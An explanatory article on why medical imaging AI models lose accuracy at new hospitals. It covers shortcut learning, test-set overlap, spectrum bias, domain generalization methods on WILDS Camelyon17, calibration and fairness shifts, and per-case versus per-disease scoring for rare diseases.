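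In another experiment, the researchers trained networks to distinguish normal X-rays from 442 COVID-19 X-rays drawn from a collection covering 26 countries. Accuracy was 88% to 97% when the normal X-rays came from the NIH collection and 98% to 100% when they came from the children's collection. When a network was trained with one set of normal X-rays and tested with the other, it still detected 93% to 100% of the COVID-19 cases, but its specificity was between 0 and 1%, meaning that it diagnosed COVID-19 in practically every healthy person from the unfamiliar collection.

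The networks may have learned to recognize children in addition to scanners, so differences between patients may explain part of this. The original scores are still misleading, because a network that separates adults from children has not learned to find COVID-19. Some public collections are worse than others. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested whether networks built to detect a single image property could separate COVID-19 cases from the rest. Sharpness and contrast were enough in COVIDx, a popular collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

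### Identical machines and imported cancers

Even two machines of the same model can differ enough to give a neural network a shortcut. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) studied a newer kind of scan that sends pulses of laser light into tissue and records the resulting sound waves. The images came from two machines of one model and showed patients with and without peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs. One machine had broken sensors, and the other had sensors that responded slightly too early. The researchers corrected these faults as well as they could, but a network could still identify the machine with an AUC of 1.0. With images at several wavelengths, a patch 3 millimetres square was enough for an AUC of 0.98.

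They then varied the strength of the link between machine and disease in the training data, measured by the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables. With equal numbers of patients on each machine, a value of 0.5 could mean that 75% of the patients on one machine and 25% of those on the other had the disease. A classifier trained at 0.5 did well on test data with the same or a stronger link, but its AUC dropped steadily as the link in the test data weakened and then reversed. A classifier trained with no link performed about equally well on all the test sets. When the link in the training data was perfect, the classifier's answers depended only on the machine.

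Cancers are rare in screening programmes, so developers are tempted to add cases from elsewhere, which can create the same problem. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on mammograms from the Newfoundland and Labrador screening programme in Canada and got an AUC of 0.737 on new patients there. They then added abnormal mammograms from an American collection, a Chinese one, or both, while all the normal ones still came from Newfoundland. On the same test patients, the AUC fell to between 0.620 and 0.644. A classifier built on the same encoder could tell the three collections apart almost perfectly, even though the researchers had prepared all the images identically. Every added image was abnormal, so the model could learn to treat an image's origin as a sign of disease, which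 didn't help on test images that all came from Newfoundland.

Most of these experiments deliberately tie the disease to the source. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) did this with Spanish chest X-rays, chosen so that the disease always went with one way of taking the image. Its model was 97.9% accurate on those X-rays and about 40% accurate once that link was broken. These experiments show that networks will use a strong shortcut when the data contain one. They give little evidence of how much an ordinary model from a single hospital depends on shortcuts, because the links there are weaker.

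To find out whether a model relies on a cue, *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) recommends changing the cue while keeping the medical content the same, and seeing whether the diagnosis changes. Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, ran a similar test on a collection of brain scans in which almost all the scans without a tumour came from one source. With the brain blacked out, simple classifiers could still identify which of four categories (three kinds of tumour, or none) an image belonged to 84% to 89% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The fully trained diagnostic models dropped to between 26% and 40% on those images, but lost only about one percentage point when the background was blacked out instead. They evidently relied mostly on the brain, even though the background also predicted the category well.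 The test can't rule out shortcuts within the brain area, such as contrast typical of one source.

### Tests that are too easy

Overlap between the training and test data can also inflate a score, even when the model has learned no shortcut. The brain scans that Asare used come from a public collection of 7,216 images that many developers test on, with a test set already marked off. A pixel-by-pixel comparison showed that 36% of the test images had a near-duplicate in the training set. Of the 305 test images with known patient identities, 296 showed people who also appeared in the training set. Six models were 94.5% to 95.6% accurate on the whole test set, but only 90.3% to 91.7% on the 773 images with no known overlap. Overlap probably doesn't explain the entire drop. Removing shared patients also removed nearly all the images from one source on which the models were more than 98% accurate,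 so the remaining images may have been harder.

An external test can have the same fault. Asare also obtained 5,941 scans that their publishers describe as coming from a hospital in Bangladesh, and found that 72% were near-duplicates of images in the first collection. On the remaining 1,675, the models' accuracy ranged from 77.6% to 95.0%. The lowest score came from a medical foundation model that had scored highest, at 99.4%, on the data used to choose settings.

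Scores can come out too high when a model is tested on clear-cut cases. David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein described this problem in 1978, when they asked why so many diagnostic tests had looked excellent at first and later proved to be of little value. Early studies often compared people who were plainly ill with people who were plainly well. Doctors don't need a test for either group, and the patients in between are harder to classify. The resulting overestimate became known as spectrum bias. Suppose a pneumonia model wrongly flags 2% of people with clear lungs and 30% of people with heart failure. If all the comparison patients have clear lungs, its specificity is 98%. If a quarter of them have heart failure instead, it is 91%.

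Researchers can introduce spectrum bias by trying to get reliable labels. In *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* (2024), Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues accepted a COVID-19 X-ray only if the patient had a positive laboratory test, three radiologists saw signs of the disease, and a later X-ray showed those signs progressing. They accepted a comparison X-ray only if three radiologists found nothing wrong. These rules excluded infected people with normal-looking lungs and everyone with some other lung disease, the patients a model is most likely to misclassify.

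Mammography research has a similar problem, because most public collections contain mainly clear cancers and few normal or subtle cases. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues cite a group whose models reached an AUC of 0.905 on a small curated collection and at most 0.621 on the Newfoundland screening data. The two datasets also differ in ways other than how clear their cases are, so spectrum bias is only one likely reason for the gap.

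Labels that software takes from radiologists' reports contain errors. Random errors usually lower a model's score, because no model can predict them. This is probably why the model from Maryland scored higher in Hanoi, where the labels were cleaner. But errors raise the score when they follow a pattern that a model can learn, because the same software labelled the training and test images, and the model gets credit for repeating the software's mistakes. At Mount Sinai, the software counted an X-ray as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. If radiologists raise that possibility more readily for ward patients, a model that recognizes ward X-rays will predict the labels better than it predicts the disease. It is hard to tell how often this happens without labels from another source.

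Repeated tuning on one benchmark can inflate scores. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 90%, on the same 400 images. Chance gives each score a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 400), or 1.5 percentage points. If the versions made independent errors, the best of the 20 would score about 92.8% on average, and the developer would report an improvement that doesn't exist. Real versions make many of the same errors, which reduces the effect, but many teams may test thousands of versions on a popular benchmark.

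Fitting even a small part of a system to the test data can raise its score. Asare trained a simple program to combine the outputs of the six brain-scan models. The combination was 95.8% accurate when the program was trained on separate data, and 97.5% accurate when it was trained on four fifths of the test set and scored on the remaining fifth, in rotation. No image was used to train the version of the program that classified it, so the gain came from adapting to the test set's particular mix of images.

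### Harder patients

A fall in accuracy may instead be due to case mix, meaning that the model learned the disease well but was then tested on patients in whom it is harder to see. The three hospital systems in the pneumonia experiment did treat different kinds of patients. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Zech and colleagues give the lack of detail about patients as their study's main limitation, because it kept them from working out what caused the differences between hospitals.

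A shortcut can also reflect real differences in case mix. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* points out that the hospital or scanner is often correlated with how ill the patients are and why a doctor referred them. At Mount Sinai, patients on a ward did have a higher risk of pneumonia than those in the emergency department, and a doctor would reasonably take that into account. A model that does the same is using local prevalence correctly. But the doctor already knows where the patient is, so the model adds nothing by inferring it from the image, and the correlation may not hold at the next hospital.

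An external test can't always distinguish between the two explanations, and it can fail to detect a shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, and many of the NIH X-rays labelled with a collapsed lung already show the tube. A model that relies on tubes would score well at any hospital that treats the condition this way, but it would miss the untreated patients in the emergency department who need the diagnosis most.

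The Dutch study of heart valve patients is good evidence that case mix matters, since differences in the mix of patients explained much of the loss in performance. Those models used patient records, which describe the case mix directly. The result may not carry over to X-rays, because an image model has many more ways to identify a hospital.

### Dividing a fall into its causes

Both explanations can be true of the same model, and it is possible to estimate how much each contributes. Divide the patients into groups that differ in difficulty. Overall accuracy is then each group's share of the patients multiplied by the accuracy in that group, added up. A change in the shares means that the patients have changed. A change in accuracy within a group means that the same kind of patient now gets a wrong answer more often, because the relation between the findings and the diagnosis has changed.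 Here is an invented example:

| | Training hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with no other lung or heart disease | 80% | 40% |
| Accuracy among them | 95% | 95% |
| Patients with another lung or heart disease | 20% | 60% |
| Accuracy among them | 75% | 65% |
| Overall accuracy | 91% | 77% |

Accuracy fell by 14 points, from 91% to 77%. With the new hospital's mix of patients, accuracy at the training hospital would have been 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 75 = 83%. By this calculation, the change in patient mix accounts for 8 points (91 to 83) and the changed relation for 6 (83 to 77).

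The split depends on the order of the steps. Starting with the new accuracies and the old mix of patients gives 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 65 = 89%, which attributes 2 points to the changed relation and 12 to the change in patients. The two splits differ because the model got worse only in the second group, which is three times as common at the new hospital.

Tiffany Cai, Hongseok Namkoong and Steve Yadlowsky proposed a way around this in 2023. They compare the hospitals on a shared mix made up of the kinds of patients that both of them see. If a group's share is *p* at the training hospital and *q* at the new one, its weight in the shared mix is proportional to

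*p* × *q* ÷ (*p* + *q*)

In the example, the weights are 64% and 36%. On this shared mix, the model is 87.8% accurate at the training hospital's rates and 84.2% accurate at the new hospital's. Of the total fall in accuracy, 3.2 points come from moving to the shared mix, 3.6 from the changed relation, and 7.2 from moving from the shared mix to the new hospital's own mix. The last part includes patients whom the training hospital rarely or never saw, and nobody can say how accurate the model would have been for them there.

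An overall score can be divided into contributions from each patient group if it averages over patients, as accuracy and sensitivity do. The AUC compares patients in pairs, and some pairs contain patients from two different groups, so it can't be divided the same way.

The result also depends on which patient details are recorded. If these are only age and other illnesses, a shortcut will appear as a changed relation, but so will a new scanner, a different definition of the disease, or unrecorded differences in severity. A large second part therefore doesn't prove that the model learned a shortcut. To separate these causes, researchers have to change them one at a time.

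Menéndez Fernández-Miranda and colleagues came close to doing so at two Spanish hospitals. They trained a network on 300 X-rays from one model of Fujifilm machine at the first hospital, then tested it on sets of 94 X-rays, half of them from patients with COVID-19. With the same model of machine at the second hospital, the AUC was 0.098 lower. With a Carestream machine there, which processes images differently, the AUC fell by another 0.091. With a General Electric machine, which also converts X-ray exposure into brightness by a different rule, it fell by a further 0.146, and the network did no better than guessing.

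By this count, equipment caused about 0.24 of the 0.335 fall, and other differences between the hospitals caused about 0.10. The sets were small, and the second hospital did not assign patients to machines at random, so some of the apparent effect of equipment may come from differences between the patients examined on each machine. The study admitted only clear-cut cases, so subtle disease is unlikely to explain much of the fall.

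## Can a model that transfers be built from the training hospitals alone?

Developers usually have no data from a new hospital before a model is used there, but they may have data from several others and can use the differences among those to guess what might change. Researchers have proposed many training methods that do this to prevent a loss of accuracy. Most have done little better than ordinary training, although developers can do more when they know in advance which differences to expect.

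### Average loss, worst hospital and invariance

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. For one image, a common choice is −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Let *L*₁ to *L*ₖ be the average losses at *k* training hospitals, which supplied *n*₁ to *n*ₖ of the *n* images. Ordinary training, which researchers call empirical risk minimization, minimizes the average over all images:

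average loss = (*n*₁/*n*) × *L*₁ + … + (*n*ₖ/*n*) × *L*ₖ

When a model is trained on pooled data, hospitals that supplied more images have more influence on the model. It should work at a new hospital if that hospital's images resemble a random sample of the pooled data.

Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) minimizes the loss at the hospital where the model does worst:

worst loss = max(*L*₁, …, *L*ₖ)

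Suppose three hospitals supplied 60%, 30% and 10% of the images. One model's losses at them are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.60, and another's are 0.20, 0.20 and 0.25. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, so it selects the first model, whose average is 0.15 against 0.205. Group DRO minimizes the worst hospital's loss, so it selects the second, whose worst loss is 0.25 against 0.60. The limit of 0.25 also applies at any new hospital whose patients are a mixture of those at the three training hospitals, since a weighted average can't exceed its largest term. The limit may not hold at a hospital with a stain or scanner that none of the three used.

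Invariance methods keep the average loss but add a penalty when something about the model differs between hospitals:

average loss + λ × penalty

The constant λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. In a method called CORAL, the penalty for two hospitals is

‖*m*₁ − *m*₂‖² + ‖*C*₁ − *C*₂‖²

where *m* is the average of the model's features at a hospital and *C* describes how those features vary together. The penalty is zero when the features have the same averages and the same pattern of variation at both hospitals. CORAL therefore assumes that good features are distributed alike everywhere, which is wrong when the patients differ. If 40% of patients at one hospital have the disease and 5% at the other, a feature that marked the disease perfectly would have averages of 0.40 and 0.05, and CORAL would penalize it.

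Invariant risk minimization (IRM) allows the features to differ but requires them to predict the disease in the same way. One version multiplies all the model's scores by a number *w* and examines how the loss at each hospital changes:

penalty = (slope of *L*₁ at *w* = 1)² + … + (slope of *L*ₖ at *w* = 1)²

A slope of zero means that neither stronger nor weaker scores would reduce the loss at that hospital. If a feature predicts disease strongly at one hospital and weakly at another, no single weight for that feature suits both, and the penalty pushes the model towards other features. IRM assumes that a relation that holds at all the training hospitals will also hold at the new one. It can't remove a shortcut that the training hospitals share, such as the chest tubes in X-rays of collapsed lungs.

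*DISCERN* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) warns that suppressing differences between hospitals can remove information about the disease. In a simplified version of its example, half the patients are sick, and a measurement rises with both sickness and age. At the training hospital, 90% of patients are either old and sick or young and healthy, so a rule that uses only age is wrong 10% of the time. At a new hospital with the opposite pattern, it is wrong 90% of the time. A rule that subtracts the effect of age from the measurement is wrong about 2% of the time at both hospitals, but it couldn't be used if a method had removed all information about age.

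Their own method uses differences between training cohorts to estimate which part of the evidence comes from how each cohort recruited its patients. In experiments they call exploratory, they moved models between two databases in both directions. The method predicted deaths in intensive care with an AUC 0.036 higher than ordinary training in one direction and 0.035 higher in the other.

### Three hospitals for training and a fifth for the test

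The best-known test of these methods on medical images is part of *WILDS*, a benchmark by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020). It uses Camelyon17, a collection of 50 lymph node slides from breast cancer patients, with ten slides from each of five Dutch hospitals. The researchers cut the slides into about 450,000 small patches, and the model predicts whether the centre of each patch contains tumour. They balanced the patches so that half have tumour in the centre.

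Three hospitals supplied 302,436 patches for training. The researchers used 34,904 patches from a fourth hospital to choose settings and decide when to stop training. They tested on 85,054 patches from a fifth hospital, which they picked because its slides looked the most different. They trained a DenseNet-121 network from scratch ten times with each method, changing only the random numbers that affect training. The table shows average accuracy and, for the fifth hospital, the standard deviation over the ten runs.

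| | Training hospitals | Fourth hospital | Fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.2% | 84.9% | 70.3% (± 6.4) |
| Group DRO | 93.7% | 85.5% | 68.4% (± 7.3) |
| IRM | 91.6% | 86.2% | 64.2% (± 8.1) |
| CORAL | 95.4% | 86.2% | 59.5% (± 7.7) |

No method beat ordinary training at the fifth hospital. Chance could explain the small difference for Group DRO, but CORAL was clearly worse, even though it had the highest accuracy at the training hospitals and tied for the highest at the fourth hospital. CORAL and IRM both did best on the fourth hospital's patches with the smallest penalty the researchers tried.

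The 23-point gap for ordinary training is probably somewhat larger than the effect of changing hospitals. The held-back patches from the training hospitals came from the same 30 slides as the training patches, so the 93.2% doesn't measure accuracy on new patients. The sample from the fifth hospital is also small. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of pathology foundation models, points out that the tumour patches from each hospital come mostly from two or three slides.

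When Koh and colleagues moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training set, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so that hospital's slides were not simply harder to read. Adding the one slide helped more than any of the special training methods did.

### What has raised the scores since

Networks trained from scratch in the ordinary way still do badly on this test. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) repeated this training with slight changes and got 96.6% at the training hospitals, 78.7% at the fourth hospital and 67.3% at the fifth.

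Starting with a pretrained encoder seems to help much more. In *HypCBC*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and colleagues (2026) trained only a small classifier on features from DINOv2, a frozen encoder that had learned from general images without labels. With ordinary training, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.98 at the fifth hospital. Koh and colleagues reported accuracy, which also depends on the threshold, so the size of the improvement is unclear. Still, an AUC this high shows that the features work at the new hospital. But the encoder learned from a vast collection of images from elsewhere, so the result doesn't show that the training hospitals alone are enough. *WILDS* has a separate leaderboard for models with such pretraining.

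Because the encoder was fixed, Di Salvo and colleagues could compare the training methods on equal terms. They also tested the methods on photographs of skin disease, leaving one of three skin-tone groups out of training each time, and on grading diabetic eye disease in images from a collection not used in training. The table shows AUCs on the new data.

| | Skin disease | Camelyon17, fifth hospital | Diabetic eye disease |
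|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Group DRO | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| IRM | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| CORAL | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| HypCBC | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.80 |

The older methods again did about as well as ordinary training or slightly worse. The researchers' own method, HypCBC, places the features in a curved space and adds a second branch that reduces each image to two numbers, which leaves little room for information about where the image came from. Training then pushes the main branch to match the second more closely. HypCBC's AUC was on average about two points higher than with ordinary training, but it was no higher on Camelyon17. Most of the gain came from the skin photographs, where the shift is between patient groups, not hospitals, and about 22% of the labels are wrong. The competing methods ran with default settings, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

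Some newer methods have done better on Camelyon17 without a pretrained encoder. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) presents a method that includes the variation between hospitals in its statistical model. Of the methods compared, all using the same small network, it was the most accurate at hospitals left out of training.

Outside medicine, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) had already found that many apparent gains disappear in a fair comparison. Its testbed, DomainBed, covers seven datasets, some with shifts as large as that from cartoons to photographs. Ordinary training, carefully implemented, matched the best published methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attributed earlier claims of progress partly to researchers using different networks, datasets and rules for choosing the final model.

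That choice matters because developers train many versions of a model and have to pick one without data from the new hospital. They can pick the version with the best score on held-back data from the training hospitals, or the one with the best score on a hospital left out of training. The first rule gave better results on new data in DomainBed, while Koh and colleagues found the second as good or better on their own datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a training method is incomplete without a rule for choosing the final model. If researchers choose using the test hospital, they report a score that a developer without that hospital's data could not count on.

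Developers have more success when they know what will differ between hospitals. Hospitals in Camelyon17 differ mainly in their stains, so a developer can randomly recolour the training images without changing their labels, so that shade no longer helps predict the label. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work in which this closed the performance gap between training and new hospitals on a similar dataset from the same slides. *Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* extends the idea by randomizing only differences unrelated to the disease, and improves on earlier methods on Camelyon17. This approach works for differences that someone can identify and imitate with a program, but recolouring images can't account for a hospital that defines the disease differently.

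### Whether the best model stays the best

If a better score at the training hospitals reliably meant a better score elsewhere, developers could simply keep improving the first. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found such a relation in much of machine learning. They trained thousands of models of many kinds and tested each on familiar and unfamiliar data, including photographs of everyday objects, satellite images and wildlife photographs. After a transformation that stretches the scale near 0 and 100%, most of the results fell close to a straight line:

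Φ⁻¹(accuracy elsewhere) ≈ *a* × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + *b*

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 97.5% becomes about 1.96. For satellite images, the line explained 98% of the variation between models. With *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0, a model that is 95% accurate on familiar data would be about 88% accurate elsewhere, and one that is 99% accurate would still be ahead, at about 95%.

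Miller and colleagues show mathematically how the line can arise. In their model, sick and healthy patients form two overlapping clouds of points, and in the new data the clouds are closer together or more spread out. If this change is unrelated to what any particular model relies on, it lowers every model's accuracy in a predictable way. The relation may not hold if the spread changes more in some directions than in others. A new stain could do this, because it would affect models that rely on colour more than models that rely on cell shape.

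Camelyon17 was one of their exceptions. Among models that were 95% accurate at the training hospitals, accuracy at the fifth hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The spread remained after the researchers averaged ten runs of each model. Strong random changes to the training images reduced it but didn't remove it. The researchers suggest that the spread is partly due to patches from the same slide being so similar that the test set is effectively much smaller than its 85,000 patches. In an experiment with everyday images, filling the test set with near-copies increased the spread in the same way.

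D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Many models can fit the training data equally well, and the data don't determine which one training will produce. In one of their medical examples, they trained networks to grade diabetic eye disease, changing only the random numbers used to start training. The networks did almost equally well on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied much more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

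Training on several hospitals may make a model's accuracy at a new hospital vary less between runs. On eight of the ten datasets in *WILDS*, most of them not medical, accuracy varied between runs by 2.6 points on unfamiliar data and 2.0 points on familiar data. Koh and colleagues think the two figures are close because they trained on data from several sources and chose settings using data from another source. On Camelyon17, however, repeated runs with identical settings differed widely at the fifth hospital.

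Medical results fit both accounts, depending on how much the models differ in performance. In the PathBench comparison, the old ResNet50 encoder had the lowest AUC of the four in the table on every task, both at the training hospital and elsewhere. The order of the better encoders was less stable. On two tasks, distinguishing primary lung tumours from metastases and identifying the molecular type of breast cancer, H-Optimus-1 scored slightly higher than Virchow2 at the training hospital but slightly lower elsewhere. The reversal was larger in Asare's brain-scan comparison, where the model that scored highest on the tuning data scored lowest on the outside scans.

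*When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (Zhang, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports another reversal, in two networks trained on the Stanford X-rays and tested on the Boston ones. For collapsed lungs, DenseNet-121 had a higher AUC than ResNet-50 at Stanford (0.935 against 0.914) but a lower one in Boston (0.810 against 0.836). The upper right lung was the part of the image that most influenced DenseNet-121 in 15 of 18 confident correct detections and in all eight of its confident false alarms. The researchers suspect the network had learned where collapsed lungs usually appear in the Stanford images.

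The reversal could be due to chance. The Stanford test had only 202 images, about seven of which showed a collapsed lung, and the two networks' confidence intervals overlap at both hospitals. Both AUCs fell by much more than the difference between the networks, but those falls are uncertain too. The researchers had used the same 202 images to choose the final version of each network, which tends to inflate the Stanford scores. Also, radiologists had labelled the Stanford test images, while software had labelled the Boston ones.

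### Fairness at a new hospital

A model can keep its overall accuracy at a new hospital and still become less accurate for one group of patients. Networks can infer a patient's age, sex or race from an X-ray and use it as a shortcut in predicting disease. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines whether corrections for this shortcut still work when a model is used at a new hospital. It measures the fairness gap, the difference between groups in how often a model makes a given kind of error, such as missing a disease.

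The researchers compared ordinary training with several corrections, mostly on chest X-rays. Some corrections gave more weight to smaller groups or used Group DRO with patient groups in place of hospitals. Others used adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict the patient's group from the model's features, and the features are changed until the second network can't. These corrections could narrow the fairness gap at the training hospitals without much loss of accuracy.

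A model's AUC at the training hospitals predicted its AUC at new hospitals fairly well, but its fairness gap was harder to predict. Models with small gaps at the training hospitals could have small or large gaps at new ones, depending on the disease and the patient groups. Adversarial training kept the gap smallest on average. When there was no data from the new hospital, the best rule was to choose a model whose features revealed little about the patient's group. This worked better than choosing the model with the smallest fairness gap or the highest AUC at the training hospitals.

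The rule is less suitable when the group affects how a doctor should read the image. In the example from Zhu and colleagues, the measurement meant little without the patient's age. A developer who removes information about the group may have to supply it separately, for example by giving the model the recorded age.

### Probabilities calibrated at the training hospital

Developers often correct a model's probabilities before release with temperature scaling. It divides the log odds by a constant *T*:

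log[*p*′/(1 − *p*′)] = log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] ÷ *T*

This is the recalibration formula from the earlier section with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1/*T*. A *T* above 1 moves probabilities towards 50%, and a *T* below 1 moves them towards 0% or 100%. The developer chooses the *T* that best fits held-back patients from the training hospital.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether this correction still helped in Boston. Both networks had been underconfident at Stanford, so the fitted values of *T* were between 0.75 and 0.82. To measure calibration, they sorted predictions into 15 bands by probability and averaged the difference between the predicted and observed frequencies, giving more weight to bands with more predictions. They also recorded how confident the networks were in their wrong predictions. The table shows the results in Boston before and after the correction.

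| | Calibration error | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, collapsed lung | 0.022 → 0.028 | 83% → 86% |
| ResNet-50, fluid around the lungs | 0.181 → 0.181 | 72% → 76% |
| DenseNet-121, collapsed lung | 0.049 → 0.046 | 79% → 82% |
| DenseNet-121, fluid around the lungs | 0.100 → 0.105 | 70% → 74% |

The correction barely changed the calibration error, and it made the networks more confident in their mistakes because any *T* below 1 raises the confidence of every answer, right or wrong. When *T* is 0.75, for example, 80% confidence becomes about 86%. The test showed that the networks did not need this extra confidence in Boston.

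Calibration can get better or worse at a new hospital. Before any correction, ResNet-50's calibration error for collapsed lungs was 0.080 at Stanford and 0.022 in Boston, perhaps because collapsed lungs were more common in the Boston images and the network's predictions had been too cautious. For fluid around the lungs, the error rose from 0.100 to 0.181. A developer with only the Stanford data could not have predicted that calibration would improve for one condition and worsen for the other.

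*PRISM* found a similar pattern when it moved classifiers built on eight pathology foundation models from each of the five Camelyon17 hospitals to each of the others. Their calibration depended mostly on the receiving hospital. Differences in tumour prevalence can't explain this, because half the patches at every hospital contained tumour.

Another approach is to build a classifier that becomes less certain when images are unfamiliar. Zheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology*, draw 1,000 classifiers that are all plausible given the training data and average their probabilities. Where the classifiers disagree, the average moves towards 50%. They used features from the Phikon encoder and the standard Camelyon17 split. The method's largest reductions against any competing classifier were 88% in calibration error and 90%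 in missed tumours, and the gains were greatest at the unseen hospital. The researchers trained each neural network in the comparison only once. The method would not become less certain at a new hospital where familiar-looking images carry a different diagnosis, because the classifiers would all agree on the wrong answer.

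## One overall score or separate scores for common and rare diseases

A model that keeps its accuracy at a new hospital can still fail on diseases it has seldom or never seen. Whether a test shows this depends on how researchers average the results. Suppose 95% of the patients in a test have common diseases, which the model diagnoses correctly 90% of the time, and 5% have rare diseases, which it diagnoses correctly 20% of the time. Averaged over patients, its accuracy is

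0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 20% = 86.5%

If those patients have 10 common diseases and 90 rare ones between them, its accuracy averaged over diseases is

(10 × 90% + 90 × 20%) ÷ 100 = 27%

Both figures are correct. They are the per-case average (also called micro) and the per-disease average (macro), and they differ only in their weights:

overall score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*_D*a*_D

Here *a* is the share of patients with a given disease whom the model diagnoses correctly, and *D* is the number of diseases. The weight *w* is the disease's share of the test cases in the per-case average and 1/*D* in the per-disease average.

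Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, interprets the per-case average as the chance that the model is right about a patient drawn at random from the test set. The per-disease average is the chance that it is right about a patient drawn at random from those with a randomly chosen disease. Adding patients with a common disease changes the per-case average but not the per-disease average, as long as accuracy on each disease stays the same. Two other averages across diseases, macro precision (the average positive predictive value) and macro F1, do change with the mix of patients, because more patients with a common disease means more of them wrongly given a rare diagnosis.

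### The case for each kind of score

The main argument for the per-case average is that it counts patients. If the test has the same mix of diseases as the clinic, and every correct diagnosis is worth the same, the model with the higher per-case average does more good. The per-disease average can favour a different model:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on common diseases | 90% | 88% |
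| Accuracy on rare diseases | 20% | 50% |
| Per-case average | 86.5% | 86.1% |
| Per-disease average | 27% | 53.8% |

Among 10,000 patients, model B correctly diagnoses 150 more people with rare diseases than model A, but 190 fewer with common ones. Model A is better if all diagnoses count equally, but model B is better if a correct diagnosis of a rare disease is worth more than 190 ÷ 150, or about 1.27, times as much as one of a common disease. That weighting seems plausible, because doctors often recognize common diseases without help, whereas patients with rare diseases wait an average of four to eight years for a diagnosis, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

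The per-case average is also more stable. Suppose the test of model A has 1,800 patients, with 171 for each common disease and one for each rare disease. The margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points for the per-case average and 7.4 points for the per-disease average, because the 90 patients with rare diseases determine 90% of the per-disease average.

A per-disease average can also give most of its weight to diseases that almost nobody has. Nguengang Wakap, Lambert and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases*, analysed 3,585 rare diseases and estimated that 84.5% of them affect fewer than one person in a million. About four fifths of all patients with rare diseases have one of just 149 diseases (4.2% of those analysed). *The estimated burden of rare diseases in South Africa using Orphanet* similarly reports that 84% of rare diseases account for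 less than 1% of the patients. A developer could therefore raise a per-disease average considerably by improving a model on diseases that most hospitals will never see.

The argument for separate scores is that neither the per-case average nor the per-disease average shows where a model fails. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with 100 cases in three classes. The per-case average is 80% and the per-disease average is 74.4%, but only the separate scores for each class show that the model misses half the cases in one of them. An overall score also applies only to the mix of diseases in the test. A hospital with separate scores can combine them using its own mix, or give more weight to diseases that are dangerous to miss.

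Dividing the diseases into groups doesn't remove the choice of average, because each group needs one too. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, tested diagnostic programs on published records of patients with genetic diseases. Their less rare group has 1,167 patients with 81 diseases, but 405 of the patients have the same one, neurofibromatosis type 1, which causes tumours to grow on nerves. Small language models were right about 40% of the time in this group per case but only about 10% per disease. The researchers also tested a simple program that ranks diseases by how well their known features match the patient's:

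| | Less rare diseases | Rarest diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Per-case average | 31.4% | 25.6% |
| Per-disease average | 12.7% | 23.3% |

The program seems to do worse on the rarest diseases by one average and better by the other. Researchers who report results for common and rare diseases therefore need to say how they averaged within each group, and preferably give both averages.

### Three meanings of "rare"

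A disease can be rare in the population, in the training data, or at a particular hospital. Researchers who study the first kind mostly use Orphanet, a European database of rare diseases. It sorts diseases into bands by prevalence:

- more than 1 in 1,000
- 6 to 9 in 10,000
- 1 to 5 in 10,000
- 1 to 9 in 100,000
- 1 to 9 in 1,000,000
- fewer than 1 in 1,000,000

European Union law uses the common limit of 1 in 2,000 people (5 in 10,000). The US law of 1983 set the limit at 200,000 people in the country, then about 8.6 in 10,000. Researchers also define "ultra-rare" differently. Jiang and colleagues use it for a disease that affects five people in a million, but Nguyen and colleagues and *Rare disorders have many faces* call such a disease only "rare". Results for ultra-rare diseases from different papers may therefore cover different diseases.

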